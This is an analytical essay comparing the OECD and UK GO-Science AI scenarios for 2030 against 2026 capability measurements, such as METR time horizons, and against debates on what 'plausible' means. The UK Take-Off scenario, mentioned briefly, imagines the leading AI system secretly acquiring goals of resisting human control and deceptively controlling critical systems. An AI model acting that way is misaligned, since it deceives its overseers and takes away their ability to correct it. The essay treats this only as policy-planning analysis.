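The fifth 2023 scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", scored 5 for capability and access, 2 for use, and 1 for safety and cooperation. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off.

In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 cools investment, and organisations give AI little freedom to act. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts chip supplies, openly downloadable models come close to the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms, and people still direct and review most of the work. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, and only half the workers AI replaces find new jobs. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, the leading system secretly acquires goals of resisting human control, and officials dismiss the warnings because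 of rivalry with China.

The five scenarios use three capability trajectories. Slow Burn and Open Frontier use the slowest, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy use the middle one, and only Take-Off uses the fastest.

| AI in 2030 | Progress has slowed | Progress has continued | Progress has taken off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Beats experts where answers are easy to check, as in software, but is weaker at strategy, negotiation and original ideas | Matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
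| Length of tasks | Days, in easily checked fields | A month or longer | Any length |
| Learning after release | Basic, with poor retention | Adapts by using stored knowledge and through fairly regular retraining | Continuous |
| Role in AI research | Speeds it up but does not fully automate it | Automates a large share, with diminishing returns | Automates it and rapidly improves itself |
| Robots | Repetitive precision work in factories | Some tasks in changing surroundings, mostly in industry | Complex tasks in many industries |

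These descriptions are easier to picture than the OECD's scores on nine scales, but they are less precise. GO-Science gives no success rate for tasks that take "days" or "a month". No scenario has a capability score of 2 or 4, so planners get three widely spaced points.

### Where the slowest path starts

GO-Science says that even a capability score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". In both slow scenarios, rapid progress lasts until 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code, and in Open Frontier it can run cyberattack campaigns that last for weeks.

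In the slowest of the OECD's four scenarios, published four months earlier, AI stays at about its 2025 level. The UK has no equivalent, and its slowest trajectory matches the OECD's second-slowest, in which progress slows. Applying the OECD's rule for that scenario to GPT-5's 50% time horizon gives about 62 hours by mid-2030, or nearly eight working days, which fits the UK's "days". Both bodies also describe month-long tasks if progress continues and tasks of any length if it accelerates.

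Timing partly explains why the UK scenarios don't include a stall. The 12-hour time horizon of February 2026, which came too late for the OECD, was already well above the limit in the OECD's rule for a stall. That is a good reason not to repeat a stall at the 2025 level, but GO-Science could have described one at the mid-2026 level. Without one, officials miss a useful test of some plans. For example, a department might order a casework system assuming that suppliers will soon offer agents reliable enough to run it. AI improves for at least two more years in every UK scenario, so officials never have to consider what they would do if those agents did not arrive.

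The agreement on the other three speeds is also weaker support than it looks, because Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, was among the outside experts who advised GO-Science or reviewed its work.

The meaning of a score changed between the two UK sets too. In the 2023 scenario with a capability score of 1, AI in 2030 struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision. In the 2026 scenarios with the same score, it outperforms expert programmers. The score for the "Wild West" scenario fell from 3 to 1 when it became Open Frontier, because GO-Science wanted it to represent a slowdown, yet the AI it describes became far more capable. In 2023 the scenario's main advance was convincing text, cloned voices and long, high-quality video. A reader who compared only the numbers would think GO-Science had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

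### Leaving out UK policy

Both sets of scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, so that departments can add a policy and see how it would perform. If a scenario already included a law on AI safety, departments couldn't use it to test what that law would change. The 2023 report calls the assumption of no new action implausible. The unemployment in Transformation Economy is therefore not a forecast, since a government would probably respond well before 2030.

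It is hard to keep government decisions out of a scenario entirely. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, agree on international safety standards with other allies. The scenario therefore assumes a major British policy decision, and an official who wants to test the value of joining such an agreement would first have to remove that assumption. The scenario also has AI transforming public services, which could hardly happen unless ministers decided to buy it.

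### Overlapping scenarios

GO-Science says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will combine elements of all of them or move from one to another. This departs from the usual logic of morphological analysis, in which each combination takes one value per variable and so excludes the others. Johansen used the method to sort every external security challenge to Norway into six non-overlapping classes, from strategic attack to peacetime military operations.

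The UK's looser approach of letting scenarios overlap makes sense for most of its uncertainties. Britain could have the job losses of Transformation Economy and the safety standards of Augmented Growth, or spend three years in Slow Burn before a breakthrough starts a take-off. Overlap does not work for capability on a given date, because the best AI systems cannot both outperform experts at nearly everything and be worse than skilled people at strategy. It also makes it hard to tell afterwards which scenario happened, or to give each one a probability, and GO-Science does not try to assign probabilities.

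### Capable AI that few people use

GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, because reliable systems are useful for more tasks and people trust them more. In its Slow Burn scenario, firms adopt AI at the pace of electrification. In Augmented Growth, they adopt it at the pace of smartphones, and about half of businesses use it. In the two most disruptive scenarios, they adopt it faster than any earlier technology.

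Every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access is limited or if laws, habits and organisations discourage its use. The only such scenario in the 2023 set was "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which GO-Science later merged into Take-Off.

This gap could matter a great deal to a finance ministry. If companies spend heavily on capable AI but take ten years to reorganise their work around it, the costs come long before the extra tax revenue. If a budget counted on that revenue by 2030, testing it against the five scenarios would not reveal the mistake.

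### A non-governmental design

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research by AI leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. The think tank combined morphological analysis with expert engagement inspired by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of others. It does not present this approach as one that others could simply repeat.

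The UK scenarios mostly describe the world in 2030, while CFG tells a story with specific dates, invented companies and two possible endings. In its "Plateau" scenario, progress falters as high-quality data and investment run short. In 2027 a leading developer bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI stocks crash and society settles into using cheap, useful tools. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research group removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

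The fork gives planners a specific event to watch for, which the UK scenarios rarely do. But the bad ending has both more open access to dangerous models and more capable AI, so a reader cannot tell how much of the damage comes from openness alone. The added capability also means that this ending is no longer much of a plateau.

Governments also act in CFG. In the bad ending, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The ban makes the story more believable than one in which governments do nothing about the hacking, but the story is less useful for testing such a ban because the author has already decided when it comes and what it achieves.

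### What bundling adds and hides

The main benefit of the UK design is showing how much outcomes can vary at the same level of capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have essentially the same AI. In the first, real wages rise, unemployment is stable, and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. In the second, unemployment reaches recession levels, and weak consumer spending cancels out nearly all the expected growth. Open Frontier even has more job losses than Augmented Growth, although its AI progress has slowed. A minister who had read only the OECD's scenarios could easily assume that job losses rise in step with capability.

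The cause of a slowdown also matters. In Slow Burn, the causes include poor data and the limits of current methods. In Open Frontier, the main cause is a conflict that also cuts the supply of chips, so a department would have trouble getting enough computing power even for existing AI. Scenarios based on speed alone would not distinguish between these two futures.

The UK scenarios are much less useful for working out why outcomes differ, because all five other scores change between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The unemployment could come from the dominance of two American companies, from wider adoption, or from employers choosing to replace staff instead of expanding output. A ministry choosing between competition policy and retraining would need to know which, and would have to build its own version that changed only one of them.

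This problem is more serious in Take-Off, because it is the only scenario with very capable AI. An official testing unemployment insurance against a take-off must also assume that a deceptive AI system controls critical systems and that the great powers are in an arms race. The design of unemployment insurance would hardly matter in that world. But capability could also take off while AI stays under control, and then the design would matter a great deal. One scenario in the 2023 set came closer to that future, with a capability score of 5 and a safety score of 4.

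Users of the scenarios can also drop the uncertainty about capability. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it kept the three with the most capable AI and treated advanced capability as given. This let the department concentrate on how the health service would use AI, but removed the two scenarios in which a plan that relies on advanced AI would be most likely to fail.

GO-Science partly remedies this by publishing the three capability trajectories separately, so that departments can use them without the stories. An official can combine the fastest trajectory with good security and slow adoption, or add the OECD's scenario of stalled progress as a fourth trajectory. Each new combination needs the same check for contradictions that the original 32 went through.

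## How the published paths compare with events so far

A department that adds the OECD's stalled path to the UK set is testing its plans against a world in which AI stayed at about its 2025 level. That path can be ruled out, at least for software, because by November 2026 the best systems handled tasks more than three times as long as the OECD's fastest curve implied for that date. They still fell short of a competent employee on work that requires judgement. Most of the published paths differ mainly in what happens after 2027.

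### Time horizons and the OECD's four curves

METR's newest results appear in a 20 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate. If the one-week figure refers to METR's usual 50% threshold, and a week means 40 hours, it fits the older data well. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, and 15 months of doubling every 3.6 months would raise that to 41 hours.

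The table applies the OECD's four rules to the same 137 minutes.

| Path | February 2026 | November 2026 | Reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | Never |
| Progress slows | 4 hours | 8.5 hours | June 2029 |
| Progress continues | 4 hours | 10 hours | January 2028 |
| Progress accelerates | 4 hours | 11 hours | September 2027 |
| METR's measurements | 12 hours | About 40 hours | By November 2026 |

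The curves coincide in February because the first doubling takes seven months in all of them. The 12-hour figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model, so even its lower bound was above all four curves in the month the OECD published them.

The starting point is disputable because METR measured GPT-5 on an older set of tasks than it used for Opus 4.6. Starting from the 217 minutes in the OECD's annex would bring the curves inside the February interval, but they would still be wrong in November, when the fastest would have reached 18 hours.

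ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats human completion times as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. A systematic error in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the curves' starting point and the latest measurement together, so the gap between them stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the gap, and could arise if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

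The lead is smaller at 80% success, the threshold the OECD used for its software projections. METR put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, against 47 minutes on the curves. That is four months ahead of the path for continued progress, compared with almost eleven months at 50%. The model's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon. The ratio was five and a half for GPT-5 and about seven for GPT-5.2, so the 50% horizon grew faster than the 80% horizon from one model to the next. Estimates of future reliability that assume GPT-5's success curve, including the earlier ones for 95% and 99% success, are therefore probably too optimistic.

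### The UK's three-month doubling

GO-Science cites a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. The 12-hour figure matches METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, but that estimate's confidence interval alone would allow a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.6 months.

METR's fitted trends are slower. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, even after it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. For recent models, most estimates of the doubling time are around three and a half to four months. The post *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January revision, describes growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

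GO-Science's dates explain much of the difference. Opus 4.6 set a record by a wide margin, and measuring from there to November's 40 hours gives a doubling time of about five months. Measuring from March 2024 to November 2026 gives 3.5 months. The starting value also matters, because nearly three of the UK's 7.5 doublings were below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings come easily. The three-month figure is calculated correctly, but a planner who wants a recent rate should use three and a half or four months.

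The seven-month rate has done worse, even when started from a later model. Cotra calculated in January that extending the 2019 to 2025 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The reported result is about twice that. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of computing power. METR's November figures don't show that slowdown yet.

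### Whether the pace itself is increasing

Doubling every 3.6 months is fast, but it doesn't show acceleration if the doubling time was already about four months in 2024 and 2025. The main evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, which has grown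 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is an artefact.

Under the OECD's rule for accelerating progress, the pace would be 27% above its starting level after 15 months and would not double until July 2028. A speed-up to 1.4 times the earlier pace is somewhat more than that, and 1.9 times is far more. The comparison is loose because the OECD's rule concerns task length, while METR's estimate concerns an index.

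Outsiders cannot tell from released models alone whether progress has accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public results could reflect a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes visible once unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

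METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. AI's share of the acceleration bears directly on the OECD's fastest path, which depends on AI contributing more and more to its own development. The OECD relied on conflicting trials of coding assistants when it wrote that path. An estimate from inside a leading developer is now available, although it covers only one company and tasks with clear answers.

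### New skills, paid projects and proofs

In the OECD's scenario of slowing progress, AI in 2030 still cannot robustly learn new skills. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability, because a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Either result is hard to reconcile with AI that can't learn new skills, though solving a puzzle in one session does not show that a system will remember the method in later sessions.

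The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. METR's update credits GPT-6 Astra with week-long tasks, so a model can evidently have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still fail about four in five paid projects.

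AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, discusses an AI-assisted disproof of a long-standing conjecture in algebra. In November OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

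These results go far beyond the graduate-level mathematics that Bengio and colleagues credited to AI in February, but they give little evidence about the weaknesses listed in the same report. Those included counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. A proof of a famous theorem has no bearing on the first two. Week-long software tasks are better evidence on error recovery, because people and machines rarely complete a week of programming without having to fix something.

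The OECD's scenarios don't include one in which AI surpasses people at solving problems while its other abilities lag. The proofs also show that this gap matters, because AI in 2026 roughly fits that description.

### Work without a clear answer

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that no program can check the answers, so developers cannot train models for such work as they do for mathematics.

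Epoch AI reached a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with horizons based on figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. Naam finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are estimates inferred from index scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

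A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI's performance on real research work would trail its benchmark performance by a year and a half. That would delay the effects of AI without preventing them. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether the slower growth will last. If it does, the lag will keep growing, and the finding by Kwa and colleagues that AI improves on messy tasks about as fast as on clean ones will not hold for this kind of work.

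None of these tests measures output, wages or employment, so they cannot show whether events are closer to the UK's Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy scenario.

### Slower growth in computing power

By contrast, growth in one input has slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

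This makes it harder to believe the fivefold annual growth behind the larger compute projection by Bengio and colleagues. If the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, a developer has to double its share of them annually to sustain fivefold growth, and one that starts with 10% would need 80% after three years. Developers can get more training compute from a given supply by running chips for longer or moving them from serving customers to training, but both options are limited.

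Slower growth in chip sales has not slowed growth in measured capability so far. This counts against treating compute as a direct guide to capability. The effect could still appear later, though, because companies ordered the chips that today's models run on well before training those models.

### Which scenarios have lost ground

The OECD's stalled path is wrong for software at both success rates, since Opus 4.6 passed the path's ceiling for each in February. In that path, robots also stay at their 2025 level, which software time horizons can't test.

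The OECD's figures for slowing progress now look too low, but progress could still slow in the way it describes. Its path puts the 50% horizon at about 62 hours in June 2030. That is only two-thirds of a doubling above the level reported in November, so progress would have to almost stop now for the figure to prove right. If the OECD's rule for slowing progress started again from 40 hours, the horizon would reach about 630 hours by June 2030, or nearly four working months. At 50% success, that task length exceeds what the OECD describes for continued progress.

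Continued progress is the hardest scenario to judge because it now covers two very different futures. A 40-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 2,800 hours by June 2030. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches almost 160,000 hours, or close to 80 years of full-time work, which belongs in the OECD's fastest scenario even though the growth rate stays constant. The quicker trend and METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research both strengthen the case for that scenario. But it also requires AI to match people in social interaction, creativity and critical thinking, so the failures on judgement are the best reason not to treat it as established.

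Events so far have not contradicted any of the UK scenarios, partly by design. The two slow scenarios assume rapid progress until 2028, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have contradicted them. But their description of 2030, in which AI does tasks that take "days" in easily checked fields, looks dated because AI reached that level more than a year before the assumed rapid progress was due to end.

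A plateau could still begin in 2027 or later, and it might take a while to notice. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at the recent rate. With measurements that imprecise, estimates for new models would remain compatible with the old trend for much of the year after progress stopped.

### How quickly the documents age

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly doubled in the four months between the OECD's evidence cutoff and publication, and would grow a hundredfold over two years. GO-Science took longer to publish its first set of scenarios, which it developed in 2023, released in April 2025 and replaced in June 2026. The replacement cites a horizon of 12 hours, and the horizon had more than tripled within five months of publication.

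The underlying measurements also arrive late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, often publishes well after that, and does not promise to cover every important release. In mid-2026 it still had no time horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Checks on unreleased systems take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is about the time the horizon takes to double.

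GO-Science tries to keep its scenarios from dating quickly by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of tracking individual models. This works for questions such as who controls AI or how firms use it, where the arguments do not depend on recent benchmark results. But it gives officials few interim values to compare with events, so they may keep using a scenario long after its account of capability is out of date.

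The Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report* publish new evidence sooner than the full editions do. The October 2025 update reported the past year's growth in time horizons four months before the next full edition, but readers could not match that growth to any of the speeds in the January edition, which did not define them. The OECD's four curves make such a comparison possible. As early as February 2026, an update would have shown that all four were too low if it had printed the latest time horizon beside the value each curve implied for the same month.

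## What "plausible" means and where a range should end

Within months, AI capability in software was above all the curves behind the OECD's four scenarios. This does not contradict the OECD, which claimed only that each scenario was "plausible", not that progress had to stay between the curves. How strong that claim is depends on what "plausible" means, and so does which futures an assessment includes.

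### Four meanings of one word

| A future is plausible if ... | What an assessor has to do | Effect of weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| it involves no contradiction | Check that the description is consistent | None |
| known mechanisms could bring it about | Describe a causal path to it | Fewer futures pass |
| the evidence does not rule it out | Look for a disproof and fail to find one | More futures pass |
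| its probability exceeds some threshold | Estimate the probability | Depends on the assessor's starting assumptions |

Nordmann's *(Im)Plausibility2* ranks "plausible" and similar terms by strictness. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan involves no contradiction and breaks no law of nature, but nobody could build one. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, as the past shows, but not a plausible form of public transport today. Nordmann calls a scenario plausible if it is feasible and we would not be terribly surprised to see it happen. By that definition, plausibility depends partly on the audience, since an engineer at an AI company and a pensions official will find different things surprising.

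Climate researchers often ask for a mechanism before they call an outcome possible. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) discusses the hypothesis that Antarctica will add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100, partly because tall ice cliffs will collapse once the floating ice in front of them has gone. Researchers ran a three-dimensional simulation to support the claim that this might happen, which they would hardly have needed to do if "possible" meant only "not known to be false". Katzav also requires a possible outcome to be consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how things work in the field.

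### Why weak evidence widens the OECD's set

The OECD treats a scenario as plausible if the evidence does not rule it out. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios" or their variants. They also describe a path to each scenario and give reasons for and against it, which is more than this test requires. But only a disproof can remove a scenario under this test, so the stall scenario stayed in the set despite strong arguments against it. They also write that the "balance of the evidence" suggests that all the scenarios and variants are plausible. That wording implies positive support, which the lack of a disproof does not provide.

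Under this test, more futures count as plausible when the evidence is poor. Kwa and colleagues gave a confidence interval for the doubling time, and its two ends lead to horizons that differ about tenfold after five years. With a quarter of the data, the interval would be roughly twice as wide, and the horizons would differ by a factor of about 190. A wide range can therefore mean that AI could develop in very different ways, or just that the evidence is poor.

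A probability threshold limits how many mutually exclusive futures can count as plausible, even when evidence is poor. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most 20 of them can each have at least a 5% chance.

*Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña, 2019) notes that there is no consensus on what the term means or how to apply it to scenarios. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek et al., 2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". Under this definition, fewer scenarios count as plausible as the evidence gets weaker, whereas under the OECD's test more do.

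*What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (Betz, 2009) criticises the UN climate panel for including in its range only futures that it can show to be possible. Betz would keep a future in the range until someone shows it to be impossible. Climate science has found no robust upper bound for warming, which Betz sees as a reason to cut emissions further rather than a fault in this rule.

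If AI assessors could include only outcomes they had shown to be possible, they might have to drop the OECD's fastest scenario, because it depends partly on breakthroughs that nobody has made. But they would find it hard to set any upper limit if they had to show that an outcome was impossible before excluding it. A ministry responsible for cyber defence has good reason to keep a danger on its list until someone rules it out, but it can't prepare for everything on such a list.

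The rule can also be stricter than it sounds. As Katzav explains, Betz counts a claim as possible only if it is consistent with everything we know, and thinks this consistency has to be shown. Simplified models can't show it alone, because they rest on assumptions we know are false. An extrapolated time horizon has the same weakness. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) recommends distinguishing several types of possibility. An AI assessment could do this by stating beside each scenario which test it has passed.

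Others doubt that plausibility is separate from probability. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) reject the choice between the two and propose various ways to combine them. In *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, Dahlman (2024) finds twelve meanings of the word in statements about legal evidence and argues that probability can express all of them.

Dethier (2023) objects in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* that scientists who treat model results as mere possibilities cannot correct for known biases. The same objection applies to AI. An assessor who knows that past projections were too low should move the whole range upwards, but a list of possibilities gives her no way to decide how far.

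### A halt, superintelligence and a late plateau

The Centre for Future Generations writes that AI progress could plateau if any one of its inputs, such as compute, data or capital, "hits a wall". But if only compute stopped growing, progress would probably slow rather than stop, because algorithmic efficiency could still improve.

A complete halt requires gains in efficiency to stop as well. If each of these two stops has a 10% chance, the chance of both is 1% when they are independent and 10% when they always happen together. A collapse in investment could cause both, because researchers need chips to test new methods. A halt at today's level of capability therefore has a credible mechanism and passes the OECD's test. Whether it would meet a 5% threshold depends on how strongly the two stops are correlated.

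Superintelligence by 2030 is harder to judge. Hobbs and colleagues call this variant "speculative", yet include it among the futures they find plausible. They say AI could surpass people by doing human intellectual work faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or by doing intellectual work that people cannot do at all. It is fairly clear how AI could gain speed and scale, because developers can give a system far more computing power and memory than a brain has. It is much less clear how those resources would produce a new kind of thinking. The OECD also expects the variant to require AI that uses compute and data much more efficiently. The evidence may not rule out such gains, but that is no reason to expect them by 2030.

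Policymakers planning for a world with superintelligence also have to judge what would happen in that world. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared", because it involves judging both whether the world will arise and what is plausible within it. He doubts that foresight methods can settle such claims unless analysts first turn them into claims about present trends. For example, officials can investigate whether AI is speeding up AI research today, but they have no comparable way to check how a superintelligent system would affect tax revenue.

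Hobbs and colleagues also mention a future that fits none of their four headings, in which AI advances rapidly through 2027 and then plateaus. If the 40-hour time horizon of November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2027, it will reach about 490 hours. A plateau at that level would be much closer to the OECD's June 2030 figure for continued progress, about 710 hours at 50% success, than to the 62 hours for slowing progress. An official who looked only at the level in 2030 would therefore conclude that progress had continued, even though the trend since 2028 would show that it had stalled.

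A late plateau could have an ordinary cause, such as investors losing patience, and it is no stranger than the OECD's four main scenarios. The OECD leaves it out because each of its scenarios follows a single trend from 2025 to 2030. If progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate in each of the four years from 2027 to 2030, there would be 256 possible sequences, and only four would follow the same trend every year. GO-Science's two slow scenarios come closer to a late plateau, with rapid progress lasting until 2028.

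### The ends of the range are not limits

The OECD says its scenarios are not exhaustive and aim only to give a broad picture of the classes of plausible futures. Its experts also pointed to possible "unknown unknowns". The paper's wording is less consistent about where the plausible range ends. The executive summary describes a range that "includes both" a plateau and AI that broadly surpasses people, which leaves room for outcomes beyond either, but the conclusion describes a range "from" one "to" the other, which sounds as if they are the limits.

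In slides on climate modelling, Stainforth (2024) uses a more exact term, "non-discountable envelope", for a range of futures that nobody can dismiss. He describes it as a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty. The true range may be wider, but the evidence does not justify a narrower one.

A war or an export ban could leave a country below the OECD's slowest scenario by cutting it off from leading AI systems and the chips to run its own. Its ministries could then have less capable AI in 2030 than they had in 2025. The OECD's scenarios do not cover this loss because they describe the most advanced systems anywhere.

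A reader who treats the ends of a range as limits on what can happen will overestimate how thoroughly she has tested a plan. Suppose the plan depends on six uncertain quantities and works for every value within their ranges. If each range independently has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all six do is only 53%.

One remedy is to add an "other" category for futures nobody has thought of. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) discuss this idea in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, but point out that acknowledging unknown outcomes does not stop them from surprising us. They would rather get people to imagine more of those outcomes beforehand.

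### How far people stretch a range

In a common form of scenario planning, participants name the two most extreme outcomes that are "still plausible" as end points. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether that word widens people's thinking. They gave 264 graduates, recruited online, diagrams of the forces that affect Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, and figures for August 2021. Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the median house price in August 2022. The researchers asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "probable" values.

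For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £193,000 with "surprising", £91,000 with "plausible" and £76,000 with "probable". For deaths, "surprising" again produced the widest ranges, though the answers varied so much that a few enormous ones may explain much of the difference. The "plausible" and "probable" ranges for deaths did not differ significantly.

The participants were not specialists in either subject, and a wider range is not necessarily more accurate. But the experiment undermines a common argument for using "plausible" in scenario work, that the term frees people from thinking about what is likely. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest that people judge both plausibility and probability by what has happened before.

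All of the OECD's curves begin with the average doubling time since 2019, so they all missed the faster growth that followed. The OECD allowed for a wide range of changes in pace after the first doubling but almost no uncertainty about the starting pace.

One miss is limited evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow. A reader might have taken the curves as a 90% range, and thought it equally likely that such ranges contain the truth 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. A miss is five times as likely in the 50% case, so she should now give that case a probability of 83%. But the OECD never said how likely its range was to contain the truth, and the horizon in 2030 may still fall between its lowest and highest figures. The oil-demand range that Wack reproduced also failed, but he chose it to illustrate the failure of forecasts. Finding out how often experts' ranges fail would require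 counting the misses across many ranges with stated probabilities.

The width of a range doesn't show whether it contains the true value either. Derbyshire and colleagues describe two studies from the 1990s in which people gave 90% ranges before and after a scenario exercise. The researchers used the width of those ranges to measure how uncertain people felt. An assessment team could do better by asking its experts for both a range with a stated probability of containing the true value and the values that would surprise them, and publishing both.

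### Where the middle comes from

A set of scenarios can appear to have a central case even if none was intended. GO-Science sorts its five scenarios into three capability trajectories, with continued progress between a slowdown and a take-off. Adding a stall would make four trajectories, with no single middle one. Adding a decline as well would put the slowdown in the middle, with no change in the evidence about AI.

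End points have a similar effect on numerical ranges. At 80% success, the OECD's software horizons for June 2030 run from 52 minutes to about 47,000 hours. The ordinary midpoint is about 23,500 hours, but the geometric midpoint, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling, is about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The fastest scenario arbitrarily assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If that figure were 5%, the top of the range would be about 600 hours and the geometric midpoint about 23 hours, or three working days.

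Choosing scenarios for diversity can also shift the middle of a range, because it tends to favour extreme cases. The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios for diversity as well as plausibility, and they run from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The midpoint between two such extremes isn't necessarily likely. Writers who have a central expectation should state it separately and give their reasons, as the OECD partly did when it reported what its experts expected for 2030.

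## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

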